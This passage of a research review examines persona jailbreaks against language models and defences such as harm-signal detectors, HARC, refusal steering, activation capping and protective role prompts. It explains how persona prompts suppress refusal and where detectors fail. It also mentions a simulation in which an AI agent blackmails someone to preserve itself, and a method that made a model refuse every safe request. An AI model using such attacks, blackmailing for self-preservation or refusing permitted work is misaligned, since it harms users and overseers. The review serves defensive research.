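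The steering evidence comes from one model, Gemma. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences very well, but steering changed how often the model chose a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen steering test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Although the direction can control Gemma's choices, Gemma does not depend on it to make them. Removing it left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, and removing random directions changed more of them.

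### A feature for toxic characters

The persona vector method requires researchers to name a trait in advance. OpenAI's researchers avoided this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few active features out of a possible 2.1 million. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice until it became malicious in unrelated conversations, then looked for features that had become more active.

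One feature had a particularly strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced malicious answers in the retrained models. In pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature and interpret it as representing a simulated character rather than a single trait.

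This is the feature mentioned earlier that responds more strongly to persona jailbreaks than to other jailbreak prompts. However, the model that sorted the prompts counted one as a persona jailbreak only if it described a transgressive character in detail. A feature that detects unpleasant characters would show the same difference even if it did not respond to roles in general. The result is good evidence that typical persona attacks evoke a villain, as we would expect if the norm-salience view is right, but it cannot show what a nurse or librarian role does. The steering experiments also do not show that subtracting the feature would stop a persona attack, because they tested other kinds of prompt.

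The paper also describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse. If refusal training only held back malice already in the model, this version should have been malicious from the start. It scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few specific faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general malice. After training on bad advice, it became about as malicious as the ordinary version did.

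Removing a model's restraints is enough to make it help with harmful requests, but not to make it propose harm that nobody asked for. So if a model under a persona merely complies, either lost restraints or the character's norms could explain it, but the character's norms are a better explanation if the model is cruel without being asked.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field, then compared the two. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, safety, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to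 these themes, but those that had one are consistent with a mixed account, because the model became more like a villain and also lost some of its usual restraints.

Both kinds of feature affected behaviour. Strengthening a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%, without any direct change to the villain-like features. Perhaps the assistant identity and the villain-like features compete, so that strengthening one weakens the other.

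The researchers selected the features by hand from automatically generated descriptions, and only about a fifth of those they tried caused misalignment. They also studied misalignment that came from training rather than from prompts.

### Reading about a villain and speaking as one

Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each feature, to find out where the features might come from. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and coercion, and mocking political blog posts. This shows what kind of text activates the features, but not that these pages created them, especially since the models' developers have not published their training data.

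Training on the pages did not make the models coherently misaligned. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time after training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same pages, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the training attaches a character the model already knows to the assistant's role. They cannot tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing made the difference. Still, the result suggests that a model can be trained on a lot of text about villains without starting to answer as a villain.

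*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for facts. The researchers trained a classifier on Gemma-3-27B's activations to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. In some training examples, they told the model to answer everything backwards, so that the classifier would learn to track truth rather than the expected reply. They then calculated a margin by subtracting the false answer's score from the true answer's. For example, if the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the margin is 5.

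Next they put existing conversations into Gemma's context as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In another, the chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margins stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, so the classifier now scored false answers above true ones. Gemma's own answers changed too. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly, counting claims that Gemma is conscious as false.

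| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The changes followed the role closely. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. They changed much less after a science-fiction story about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it believes.

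The story's weak effect counts slightly against the idea that fiction loosens a model's restraint no matter who is speaking. But the study tested facts rather than refusals, and it asked its questions after the story, when Gemma was no longer writing as one of the characters, whereas a persona attack usually asks for the harmful answer inside the fiction.

The study also gives a reason to distrust probes when a model plays a role. When Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a related direction, it gave more "yes" answers with no prior conversation but more "no" answers after the conversation about chakras. A direction's meaning can evidently change with the context. The preference probe's reversal might therefore mean either that the sadist favours harm or that the probe measures something different when Gemma plays a sadist. The probe did predict the sadist's choices, which supports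 the first explanation, but only weakly because the correlation was so small.

### Adopted norms or accurate portrayal

A model may represent a villain's preferences only because it needs them to write the villain well. An actor playing a poisoner likewise has to understand why the poisoner enjoys poisoning people, but he doesn't use real poison.

The preference probe may have reversed because the model was portraying the character accurately. Harmless answers suit the default persona and harmful ones suit a sadist, so the probe might be measuring how well an answer fits the speaker. Gemma's probe also scored true statements higher than false ones under the default persona, but lower when Gemma played a compulsive liar. The rapid changes that Lampinen and colleagues observed also look more like portrayal than conviction.

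The steering results suggest that the probe's scores reflect more than what suits the character, because raising the score of a helpful task made the sadist choose it even though the choice was out of character. The researchers also tested prompts that set two tastes against each other, such as a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese, using tasks like a maths problem about cheese. The prompt did not specify which taste should take priority, but changes in the probe's scores closely followed changes in Gemma's choices. Gemma therefore seems to use something like preferences while it plays a role, even if they do not last beyond the role.

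Postmes and colleagues could check whether students had accepted a norm by looking at their private answers. A model's activations are the nearest equivalent, but they too change with the role. It may be impossible to find a measurement that reflects the model rather than the character it is playing.

In persona attacks, it often makes no practical difference whether the model adopts the character's preferences or only portrays them. An actor can use harmless water as a prop, but a model that accurately portrays a helpful criminal may give real criminal help. The norm-salience view requires only that the character's norms guide the answer while the character is salient.

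The distinction matters if the default persona's norms remain active during the role, as the actor's own norms do when he fills the glass with water. Gemma seemed to behave this way when given the evil prompt without steering. It chose between tasks according to the sadist's tastes but still refused requests as the assistant would.

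## Defences that make recognised harm lead to refusal

If a persona weakens a model's restraint but leaves its recognition of harm intact, a defence can read the harm signal directly and block the answer, or strengthen the link between that signal and refusal. On the restraint-removal view, either method should work equally well whether the persona is a gangster, a nurse or an indiscreet bookseller, because neither depends on the persona.

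Strengthening the link between recognised harm and refusal might not be enough if the model has also adopted a persona's norms. Suppose again that, in the refusal formula sigmoid(g·h + s·n − b), the model's estimate of harm, h, is 4 and the pull to obey, b, is 2. If a persona only cuts the weight on harm, g, from 1 to 0.25, the probability of refusal falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and restoring g returns it to 0.88. But if the model has also adopted a villain's norms (s = 0.75, n = −4), the probability falls to 0.02, and restoring g raises it only to 0.27.

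A developer could raise g to 2, which gives a refusal probability of 0.95 even for the villain. However, a model with no persona would then refuse a dark but harmless story (h = 1) half the time, up from about a quarter. Reading h directly avoids this trade-off, provided that the persona does not change h.

### Reading the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately, and they built Latent Guard on that finding. It checks whether the activation at the last token of the user's request lies closer to a cluster of harmful requests or a cluster of harmless ones. If the request looks harmful, the system can act, for example by cutting off the answer. The check adds very little computation because the model has to compute these activations anyway.

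Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks that had succeeded and harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. Latent Guard was competitive overall and did especially well on the wrongly refused requests and on persuasion, where an attacker argues for the request. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts given to Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 17.8%.

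The harm signal also survived fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful requests, so a monitor can still use it when the models no longer refuse them.

None of these tests isolated a persona, and the harm signal may be harder to locate in a roleplay prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that, among neighbouring tokens, only the last token of the instruction grouped requests by harmfulness. In a roleplay prompt, the harmful request may be in the middle, followed by directions about voice and format. Chowdhury and colleagues could measure the signal at the request because they had written the prompts and knew where the request was, but a deployed guard would have to find it.

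Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more by risk category than refusal directions did, so a guard built from examples of fraud might miss requests about weapons. Mishra and colleagues' tests suggest that the harmfulness signal may also depend largely on wording.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes HERALD, a monitor that follows the signal through all the layers instead of reading it at one. A classifier with only 288 parameters takes seven numbers that summarise the signal's path, such as its slope and the layer where it first appears. On adversarial jailbreaks, HERALD reached an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for separate guard models. (F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.) HERALD averaged 89.3 over eight benchmarks, so its jailbreak score is a poor guide to how it handles harmful requests in general.

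It may be easier to detect that a model recognises harm than to make that recognition lead to refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal seemed to depend on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the evidence for the fourth was unclear. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal may therefore reinforce the usual mechanism for refusal in one model but create a new one in another.

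### Training recognition and refusal together

In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to activate both the harmfulness and refusal signals on harmful requests. They first found the direction for each signal using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, looking at the same places in the prompt as Zhao and colleagues. They then measured how three kinds of attack affected each signal.

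In Llama-3.1-8B, a persona attack left the harm signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal, as the restraint-removal view predicts. An attack that rewrites the request pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless prompts but activated the refusal signal. An attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both signals. The pattern was less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the persona and rewriting attacks left both signals at moderate to high levels. The rewriting attack also succeeded despite an active refusal signal, so that signal alone cannot determine whether a model refuses.

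Chua and colleagues also looked for both signals in the first 32 tokens of the answer. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, the harm signal was strong while the model wrote the harmful answer, even if the prompt had not triggered it. A defence therefore has another chance to detect the harm after the answer has begun. Strangely, the refusal signal was strong too, although the researchers had defined it by contrasting refusals with harmful answers. They plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which may have exaggerated both signals.

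HARC fine-tunes a small set of added weights. For a harmful prompt, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − harm signal) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal signal)

Each signal is the cosine between the model's activation and the relevant direction. Suppose a persona attack produces a harm signal of 0.45 and a refusal signal of −0.1. The loss is 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, nearly all of it from the refusal signal, so training mainly strengthens refusal. For harmless prompts, training penalises any positive value of either signal. The same scheme applies to the answer's tokens, and two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

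This loss adds two separate penalties, so nothing in it makes refusal depend on recognising harm. The hope is that a model trained to raise both signals on the same prompts will learn to connect them. The two directions did become more similar in the layers that HARC trained, which is some evidence that it does.

The table shows the results. For the harm score, a judge model rated answers to four kinds of attack from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call this an attack success rate, but a score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that all of them were slightly harmful. XSTest and CoCoNot both test for needless refusal, and XSTest does so with safe requests worded to sound harmful.

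| Model | Harm score, before → after | XSTest refusals, before → after | CoCoNot refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

HARC made the two smaller models much more robust with little or no rise in needless refusals. That is an achievement, because a rival method, RepBend, reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's harm score to 0.019 but made it refuse every safe request in both tests. In the larger models, however, HARC increased needless refusals on both tests, and on CoCoNot they rose more than fivefold in Qwen-2.5-72B. Chua and colleagues describe this as close to the original level, which seems too favourable.

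Much of the improvement also comes from ordinary training. A version without the coupling losses was trained only to refuse harmful requests and preserve its harmless answers. Averaged over three of the attacks, it achieved about 70% of HARC's reduction in Llama-3.1-8B and about half in Qwen-2.5-7B, with coupling contributing the rest.

The evidence on persona attacks is indirect. Training moved the persona prompts into the region of ordinary harmful requests, so the models would probably refuse more of them, but Chua and colleagues did not report how often the models refused them. The most similar attack they scored places the request inside nested fictional scenes. In the two smaller models, its harm score fell from 0.245 to 0.010 in Llama and from 0.637 to 0.010 in Qwen. The code attack barely activated either signal, so HARC had little to strengthen, and the attack's score fell only from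 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama.

HARC is also easy to undo for anyone who can retrain the model. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour. This matters for open-weight models, but not much for models that users can reach only through a company's servers.

### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) provides the best test of whether restoring refusal is enough. Bosco and Srinivasan worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens as most chat models do. When a probe classifies a prompt as harmful, their defence adds the refusal direction to the model's activations throughout the answer.

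The defence cut the success rate of an attack that dictates how the answer should begin from 98.0% to 5.0%, but it cut the success rate of a persona attack only from 81.5% to 30.0%. Of 200 answers to the persona attack, 169 opened with a refusal or disclaimer, up from 13 without the defence, but some then returned to the persona and gave the harmful help anyway.

Bosco and Srinivasan therefore looked for a direction representing the persona by measuring what the attack's wording added to the activations for a harmful request. They tried strengthening refusal, suppressing the persona direction, and doing both. When they did both, they suppressed the persona at a single layer. They also tried the combination on Mistral-7B, against a stronger attack that uses a scheming, amoral character. The table shows attack success rates.

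| Change to the model | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mistral-7B, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona helped a great deal when the researchers also strengthened refusal, but did almost nothing otherwise. The combined effect was larger than the two separate effects added together. If each change only shifted the total inside the refusal formula, the separate results would predict 35% for the combination in Falcon-Mamba and 71% in Mistral. Perhaps the persona blocks refusal, as Zhong and Li argued for Llama. Refusal would then increase substantially only if the researchers both removed the block and strengthened refusal.

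A defence built on one view alone could therefore fail badly. On Mistral, strengthening refusal alone would still let the stronger attack succeed about three times in four, and suppressing the character alone would add almost no protection. Strengthening refusal even raised the success rate of a milder persona attack on Mistral from 63.5% to 78.0%.

The "persona" direction captures whatever the whole attack prompt adds, including any scenario and instructions about how to answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the character's norms were the missing part. The direction also doesn't capture all of the attack's effect. Falcon-Mamba answered only 10.5% of plain harmful requests, so suppressing a direction that carried the entire effect should have reduced attack success to about that level. Comparing a villain with a paragon would show whether the useful part of the direction depends on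 the character's morals.

The combination is also far from a general defence. It reduced the milder attack's success rate on Mistral only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it failed in two models with other architectures, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. The result also depended on where in the model the researchers intervened. At the output of Mistral's attention layers, the persona and refusal directions were nearly at right angles, so the researchers could suppress the persona while strengthening refusal. In the running total that passes from layer to layer, the cosine between the directions was about 0.75, so suppressing the persona there also cancelled the added refusal, and the stronger attack succeeded every time.

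Even where steering worked, it had no practical advantage over a much simpler rule that Bosco and Srinivasan tested, which returned a fixed refusal whenever their probe flagged a prompt. Against the attack that dictates the opening, both methods cut success to zero in this comparison, so the protection evidently comes mostly from detection. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the steered model refused 46.3% and the fixed rule 47.5%, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model.

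### Classifiers outside the model

If detecting harm accounts for most of a defence's effect, the detector can be separate from the chat model. An input classifier can check the request, and an output classifier can check the answer before the user sees it. Neither depends on why the model complied. In the library example, an output classifier with a list of murderers could block the bookseller's reminiscence whether the role had weakened the model's restraints or made norms of gossip salient.

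Recent results for such classifiers are good but depend heavily on the attack. In the HERALD comparison, a separate guard model reached an F1 score of 96.9 on adversarial jailbreaks. But the older Llama Guard 3 missed most of the persuasion prompts in Zhao and colleagues' test.

Llama Guard 3 did much better when it was given the answer as well as the request. Bosco and Srinivasan used it to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and its verdicts matched the consensus of two human raters in 94.8% of 97 cases. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a difference in this direction makes sense. An attacker can disguise a request with a respectable purpose or an elaborate character, but the answer must still contain the harmful information to be useful.

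When Llama Guard 3's labels differed from the raters', it tended to mark safe answers as harmful. This makes experimental estimates of how well a defence works conservative, but in a product the same errors would block legitimate answers.

An attacker can also target the detector. When Bosco and Srinivasan optimised prompts against their probe and steering together, attack success rose from 3.7% to 15.3%. Combining an input classifier, an output classifier and a monitor inside the model makes such attacks harder if the three make different mistakes.

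### Unfamiliar personas and harmless fiction

All the defences that read activations rely on harm producing similar readings under every persona. It may not, since the readings of Gemma's preference probe could reverse under an evil persona. Bosco and Srinivasan's harm detector failed in a similar way on RWKV-6, where it flagged every plain harmful prompt but none of the same prompts inside a persona attack.

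This result is hard to reconcile with the strong harm signals that Chowdhury et al. and Chua et al. found under roleplay. RWKV-6 may represent harm differently when it plays a role, or the detector may have relied on some feature of plain prompts that the persona wording disrupted. Either way, developers can't assume that a detector that works without a persona will also work with one.

Detectors also raised false alarms. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zamba2, those trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless prompt that the researchers put inside a jailbreak template. The detectors were apparently reacting to the template rather than the request. Adding harmless requests in jailbreak templates to the training data fixed the problem everywhere except at one of the two places tested in Zamba2. In Falcon-Mamba, for example, the false alarm rate fell from 78% to zero.

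Harmless fiction is an even harder case for these defences. A crime writer may want a gangster to threaten a shopkeeper, and a model may correctly recognise the threat as harmful. The model could sensibly write the scene and add a warning, as Llama usually did in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but training that tied recognition firmly to refusal would prevent this. The repair that Chowdhury and colleagues tested had this kind of problem in Gemma, where it also brought back refusal of harmless requests.

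Chua and colleagues measured needless refusals without assigning the model a role, so their figures don't show how HARC would treat such a story. A better test would pair two scenes in the same character's voice, one containing instructions a reader could use and the other only menace. A good defence would block the first and allow the second. Output classifiers seem most likely to pass, because they can check the finished scene for usable instructions, whereas a detector that reads only the request has to predict how the model will write the scene.

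## Defences that anchor the default persona or give a role better norms

If a model playing a character acts on that character's norms, developers can keep the default persona active during the role so that its norms still apply. Alternatively, they can let the model take on the role fully but give the character an objection to real harm.

The refusal formula illustrates what each option could achieve. If anchoring the default persona cut the weight on the villain's attitude (s) from 0.75 to 0.25 and raised the weight on harm (g) from 0.25 to 0.75, the villain's probability of refusal would rise from 0.02 to 0.5. If the villain instead objected to hurting real people as strongly as the default persona does (n = 4 rather than −4), the probability would rise to 0.88 with the role at full strength, and the villain could still approve of fictional crimes.

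Anchoring the default persona also makes sense on the restraint-removal view, since restoring the persona should restore its restraint. Giving a villain character scruples makes sense only if a character's values affect what the model does, which the strict form of the restraint-removal view denies.

### Distance from the default persona

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model is from its default persona by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. In each role, the model answered 240 questions that characters would answer differently, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work. It answered each question under five versions of the role prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.

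The researchers averaged the activations for each role, using only answers that a judge model had rated in character. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the default persona's average to get the Assistant Axis.

They also looked for the dimension along which the roles differed most, leaving the default persona out of the calculation. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants, reviewers and evaluators. The default persona lay near the consultants' end, and the dimension closely matched the Assistant Axis. Gemma's base model had almost the same dimension, so Gemma had apparently learnt this distinction before post-training, as we would expect from the persona selection model.

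Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the default persona makes harmful answers more likely. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare when the first answer was near the assistant's end.

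Correlations of that size mean that distance accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation, and much of the remainder could depend on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the default persona, but the demon led to more harmful answers, a difference that the strict restraint-removal view cannot explain.

Even the correlation between a role's distance from the assistant and harm may arise partly because more of the distant roles are bad characters. In Qwen, the traits at the assistant's end of the axis include being transparent and grounded, while those at the other end include being subversive. Lu and colleagues give a mixed interpretation, in which leaving the default persona allows the model to take on harmful traits.

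### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' defence, activation capping, stops a model from moving too far from the assistant's end of the axis. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. If x is an activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum score, capping replaces x with

x − min(x · v − τ, 0) v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the minimum τ is 3. While the model plays a role, one of its activations is (3, −1), which scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. That is 2 below the minimum, so capping adds 2v, or (1.2, 1.6). The result is (4.2, 0.6), which scores 3. An activation of (4, 3) scores 4.8, so capping doesn't change it, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both activations. Capping changes activations only along the axis, so much of what distinguishes one character from another can survive.

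The researchers applied capping to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested it against their persona attacks. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

This is a large improvement for a change that needs no training. But the attacks succeeded at least 65.3% of the time without capping, so at least a quarter of the answers would still have been harmful with it. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same tests, so capping may work somewhat less well against new attacks.

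A model can stay in its role under capping. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who dealt in insider tips. With capping, it still played the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested lawful alternatives. Steering towards the assistant had a similar effect, and most of the answers it made harmless still engaged with the question. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. This looks more like a model applying the default persona's norms within the role than one abandoning the role.

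Capping can miss some personas that help with harm, because they are close to the assistant. The compliant direction that Zhong and Li used pointed slightly towards the assistant's end of the axis, so capping would not have opposed it. Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay prompts cast the model as a professional such as a threat analyst, and analysts also lie near that end in two of Lu and colleagues' models. Capping should work best against personas far from the assistant, such as demons and pirates, and least well against a helpful consultant whose user gives a plausible reason for asking.

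Another reason capping works may be that it restores the assistant persona as well as removing the character. When Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed a persona direction without strengthening refusal, the attack succeeded almost as often as before.

A reminder in the conversation is a simpler anchor. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. After several ordinary how-to questions, the uncapped insider-trading broker drifted back towards the assistant and refused a request for help with a fake passport about half the time. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in 23 frontier models during long coding sessions and found that a single anchoring prompt largely restored the assistant's usual manner. That result concerns how the models presented themselves, not whether they refused harmful requests. If the latest message matters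 most, an attacker can undo a reminder by sending another message.

### Refusals that stay in character

Qin and colleagues designed MD-Shield to give the role better norms by training a model to refuse as the character would. They took cases from MD-Trace in which a model had complied with a harmful request, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as an inner monologue followed by a refusal. In the monologue, the character is tempted to comply for consistency, checks whether the request could cause harm outside the story, and rejects consistency as an excuse. The refusal must not mention AI or safety policies, so it has to come from the character's own standards, such as a thief's professional pride or a villain's feeling that the crime is beneath him.

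The monologue sorts requests by the harm they could do. The character refuses requests that would give someone usable help with a real crime, such as a cyberattack. If the harm is milder, the character suggests something better. For example, the assassin heroine of a fantasy series will not write a defamatory letter but proposes a lawful confrontation based on evidence. If the harm is purely fictional, as with a magic spell, the character goes ahead. Another category covers requests with both good and bad uses.

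Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only 180 of these examples, mixed with some harmless role-play. The table compares the trained model with the original and with RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1, two models that other researchers trained to reason about safety in general. It shows attack success rates, with role fidelity in brackets for tests that involved a role. Role fidelity is scored from 0 to 1 and combines a judge's verdicts on whether the answer keeps the character's voice, fits the character's values and stays in character throughout.

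| Test | Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Trace, new requests | 25.8% (0.95) | 8.6% (0.98) | 5.0% (0.93) | 10.9% (0.96) |
| MD-Trace, new characters | 7.8% (0.97) | 4.4% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.96) |
| SORRY-Bench role-play | 6.6% (0.92) | 2.3% (0.91) | 5.2% (0.70) | 2.7% (0.43) |
| Persuasion prompts | 40.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 9.8% |

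MD-Shield reduced attack success on all five tests, but RealSafe-R1 had a lower attack success rate on four of them. MD-Shield's advantage is that it stays in character, though this is clear only on SORRY-Bench, where STAR-1 was about as safe but often broke character.

The test on new characters is the most relevant to persona attacks, because an attacker can invent a character that no training example covers, but it is also the weakest. There were only 16 new characters, and with five requests each, a drop of 3.4 points would be about three answers. The defence also had little room to reduce compliance, because the original model complied with only 7.8% of requests in this test, compared with 72.0% when it played villains in Qin and colleagues' main experiment.

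Training a model to notice and reject such justifications seems to matter more than telling it to. When Qin and colleagues simply told Llama-3.1-8B to do this, attack success fell only from 44.3% to 35.5%.

MD-Shield shows that a model can refuse without returning to the default persona. It is less clear that the characters' new norms caused the improvement, because every training example also demonstrated a refusal. A comparison with the same refusals in the assistant's voice would separate the effect of the norms from the effect of training on refusals.

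### Assigning a protective role

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still assign it a role with good norms. Ziheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, argue that a role such as mother or judge brings both values and a sense of when they apply, whereas a list of principles always leaves something out. In their main experiments, they told the model that it would answer as an assistant but was also a mother and a school principal, and that it would never answer against the values of those roles. This kept the default persona and added norms to it.

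In the full method, critics prompted with the same roles also judge whether the model's draft answer is safe. If a critic objects, the model revises the draft, up to twice. With DeepSeek-V3, this cut unsafe outputs on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 81.4% to 3.6%. The table separates the effect of the role prompt from that of the critics for four of the five models, and compares the roles with a list of safety principles.

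| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Principles prompt | Roles and critics | Principles and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 59.0% | 53.2% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4% | 59.0% | 50.2% | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 12.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 16.0% | 19.8% | 3.0% | 13.6% |

In DeepSeek-V3, the role prompt accounts for 22 of the 78 points, and the critics and revisions account for 55. The role prompt accounts for a larger share of the improvement in the two Qwen models, about 60%. But on its own, it was no better than the list of principles in three of these four models.

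The roles had a clear advantage only when critics used them. Revision alone can't explain this, because the critics with principles also had two rounds. Perhaps it is easier to recognise an answer that a mother would object to than to write as a mother from the start. The headline figure therefore comes largely from checking the answer after it is written, much as the output classifiers discussed earlier do.

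The choice of role may also matter little. Ziheng and colleagues tried 29 roles one at a time on Qwen3-8B, using another benchmark, SafeEdit, and no critics. The share of safe answers was 54.0% without a role and between 73.0% and 78.5% with one. The scientist role scored the same as the mother role, and the engineering director scored higher than the judge. All the roles were respectable, and the prompt told the model not to violate their values, so the model may have responded mainly to that instruction. But naming an ethical theory instead of a role helped less, and naming consequentialism did not help at all, which counts against this explanation. A role with no obvious moral content, such as a plumber, would have been a useful control.

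The protective roles also worked in a test of a model's actions rather than its writing. In a simulation from Anthropic, an AI agent can protect itself by blackmailing someone. When the person's secret was an affair, adding the role of a principal cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. When the secret was a bribe, adding the roles of principal and mother together cut it from 36% to 8%. The test used no critics, so the prompt alone caused these reductions.

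The study does not report results for persona attacks separately, so it is unclear how well the method works against them. In such an attack, the mother persona would have to compete with whatever character the user assigned. The study also tested only harmful requests, so how many harmless ones the method blocks is unknown. Ziheng and colleagues suggest that guardians of children do well because content that is safe for children is generally safe. That standard might be too restrictive for a pathologist or a crime novelist.

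### Training a stable character

Other text in a prompt can weaken the effect of a role assigned there. Developers can instead train the default persona so that its norms are harder to displace. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. It replaces a list of standalone principles with a document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

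Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant. A model learns during post-training that the assistant is an AI, and much of its training data about AIs concerns characters like HAL 9000. They therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which including more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in pre-training made the chat model behave better, and including more descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse.

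Giving the assistant better norms does not necessarily make a model more resistant to persona attacks. If the norms belong to the assistant persona, a prompt that replaces the persona will replace them too. In Marks and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the assistant's preferences showed up in text that was not the assistant's, which suggests that the norms may extend beyond that persona. But that model came out before the new constitution, and they report no test of the constitution against persona attacks.

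Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a character-training method that outsiders can examine. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving or devoted to human flourishing. A larger model answered prompts in character, and preference training taught three small models to favour those answers over their own. Each small model then wrote about its new character and held conversations with itself, and was trained on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

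The researchers tested how deep the character went by telling the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. Models given a character through a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their character more reliably, apparently because they now treated it as their real self. They also kept it when the previous answer in the conversation came from the original model. A classifier recognised the right character with an F1 score of 0.95 in Llama, 0.86 in Qwen and 0.95 in Gemma, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the self-written texts.

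This is good evidence that training fixes a character more firmly than a prompt does. In a persona attack, though, the user gives the model a new role to play and then asks for harmful help, and Maiya and colleagues tested neither step. A model with a firmly trained character might take on other roles less readily, or it might take them on just as readily while keeping its own character underneath, as an actor does.

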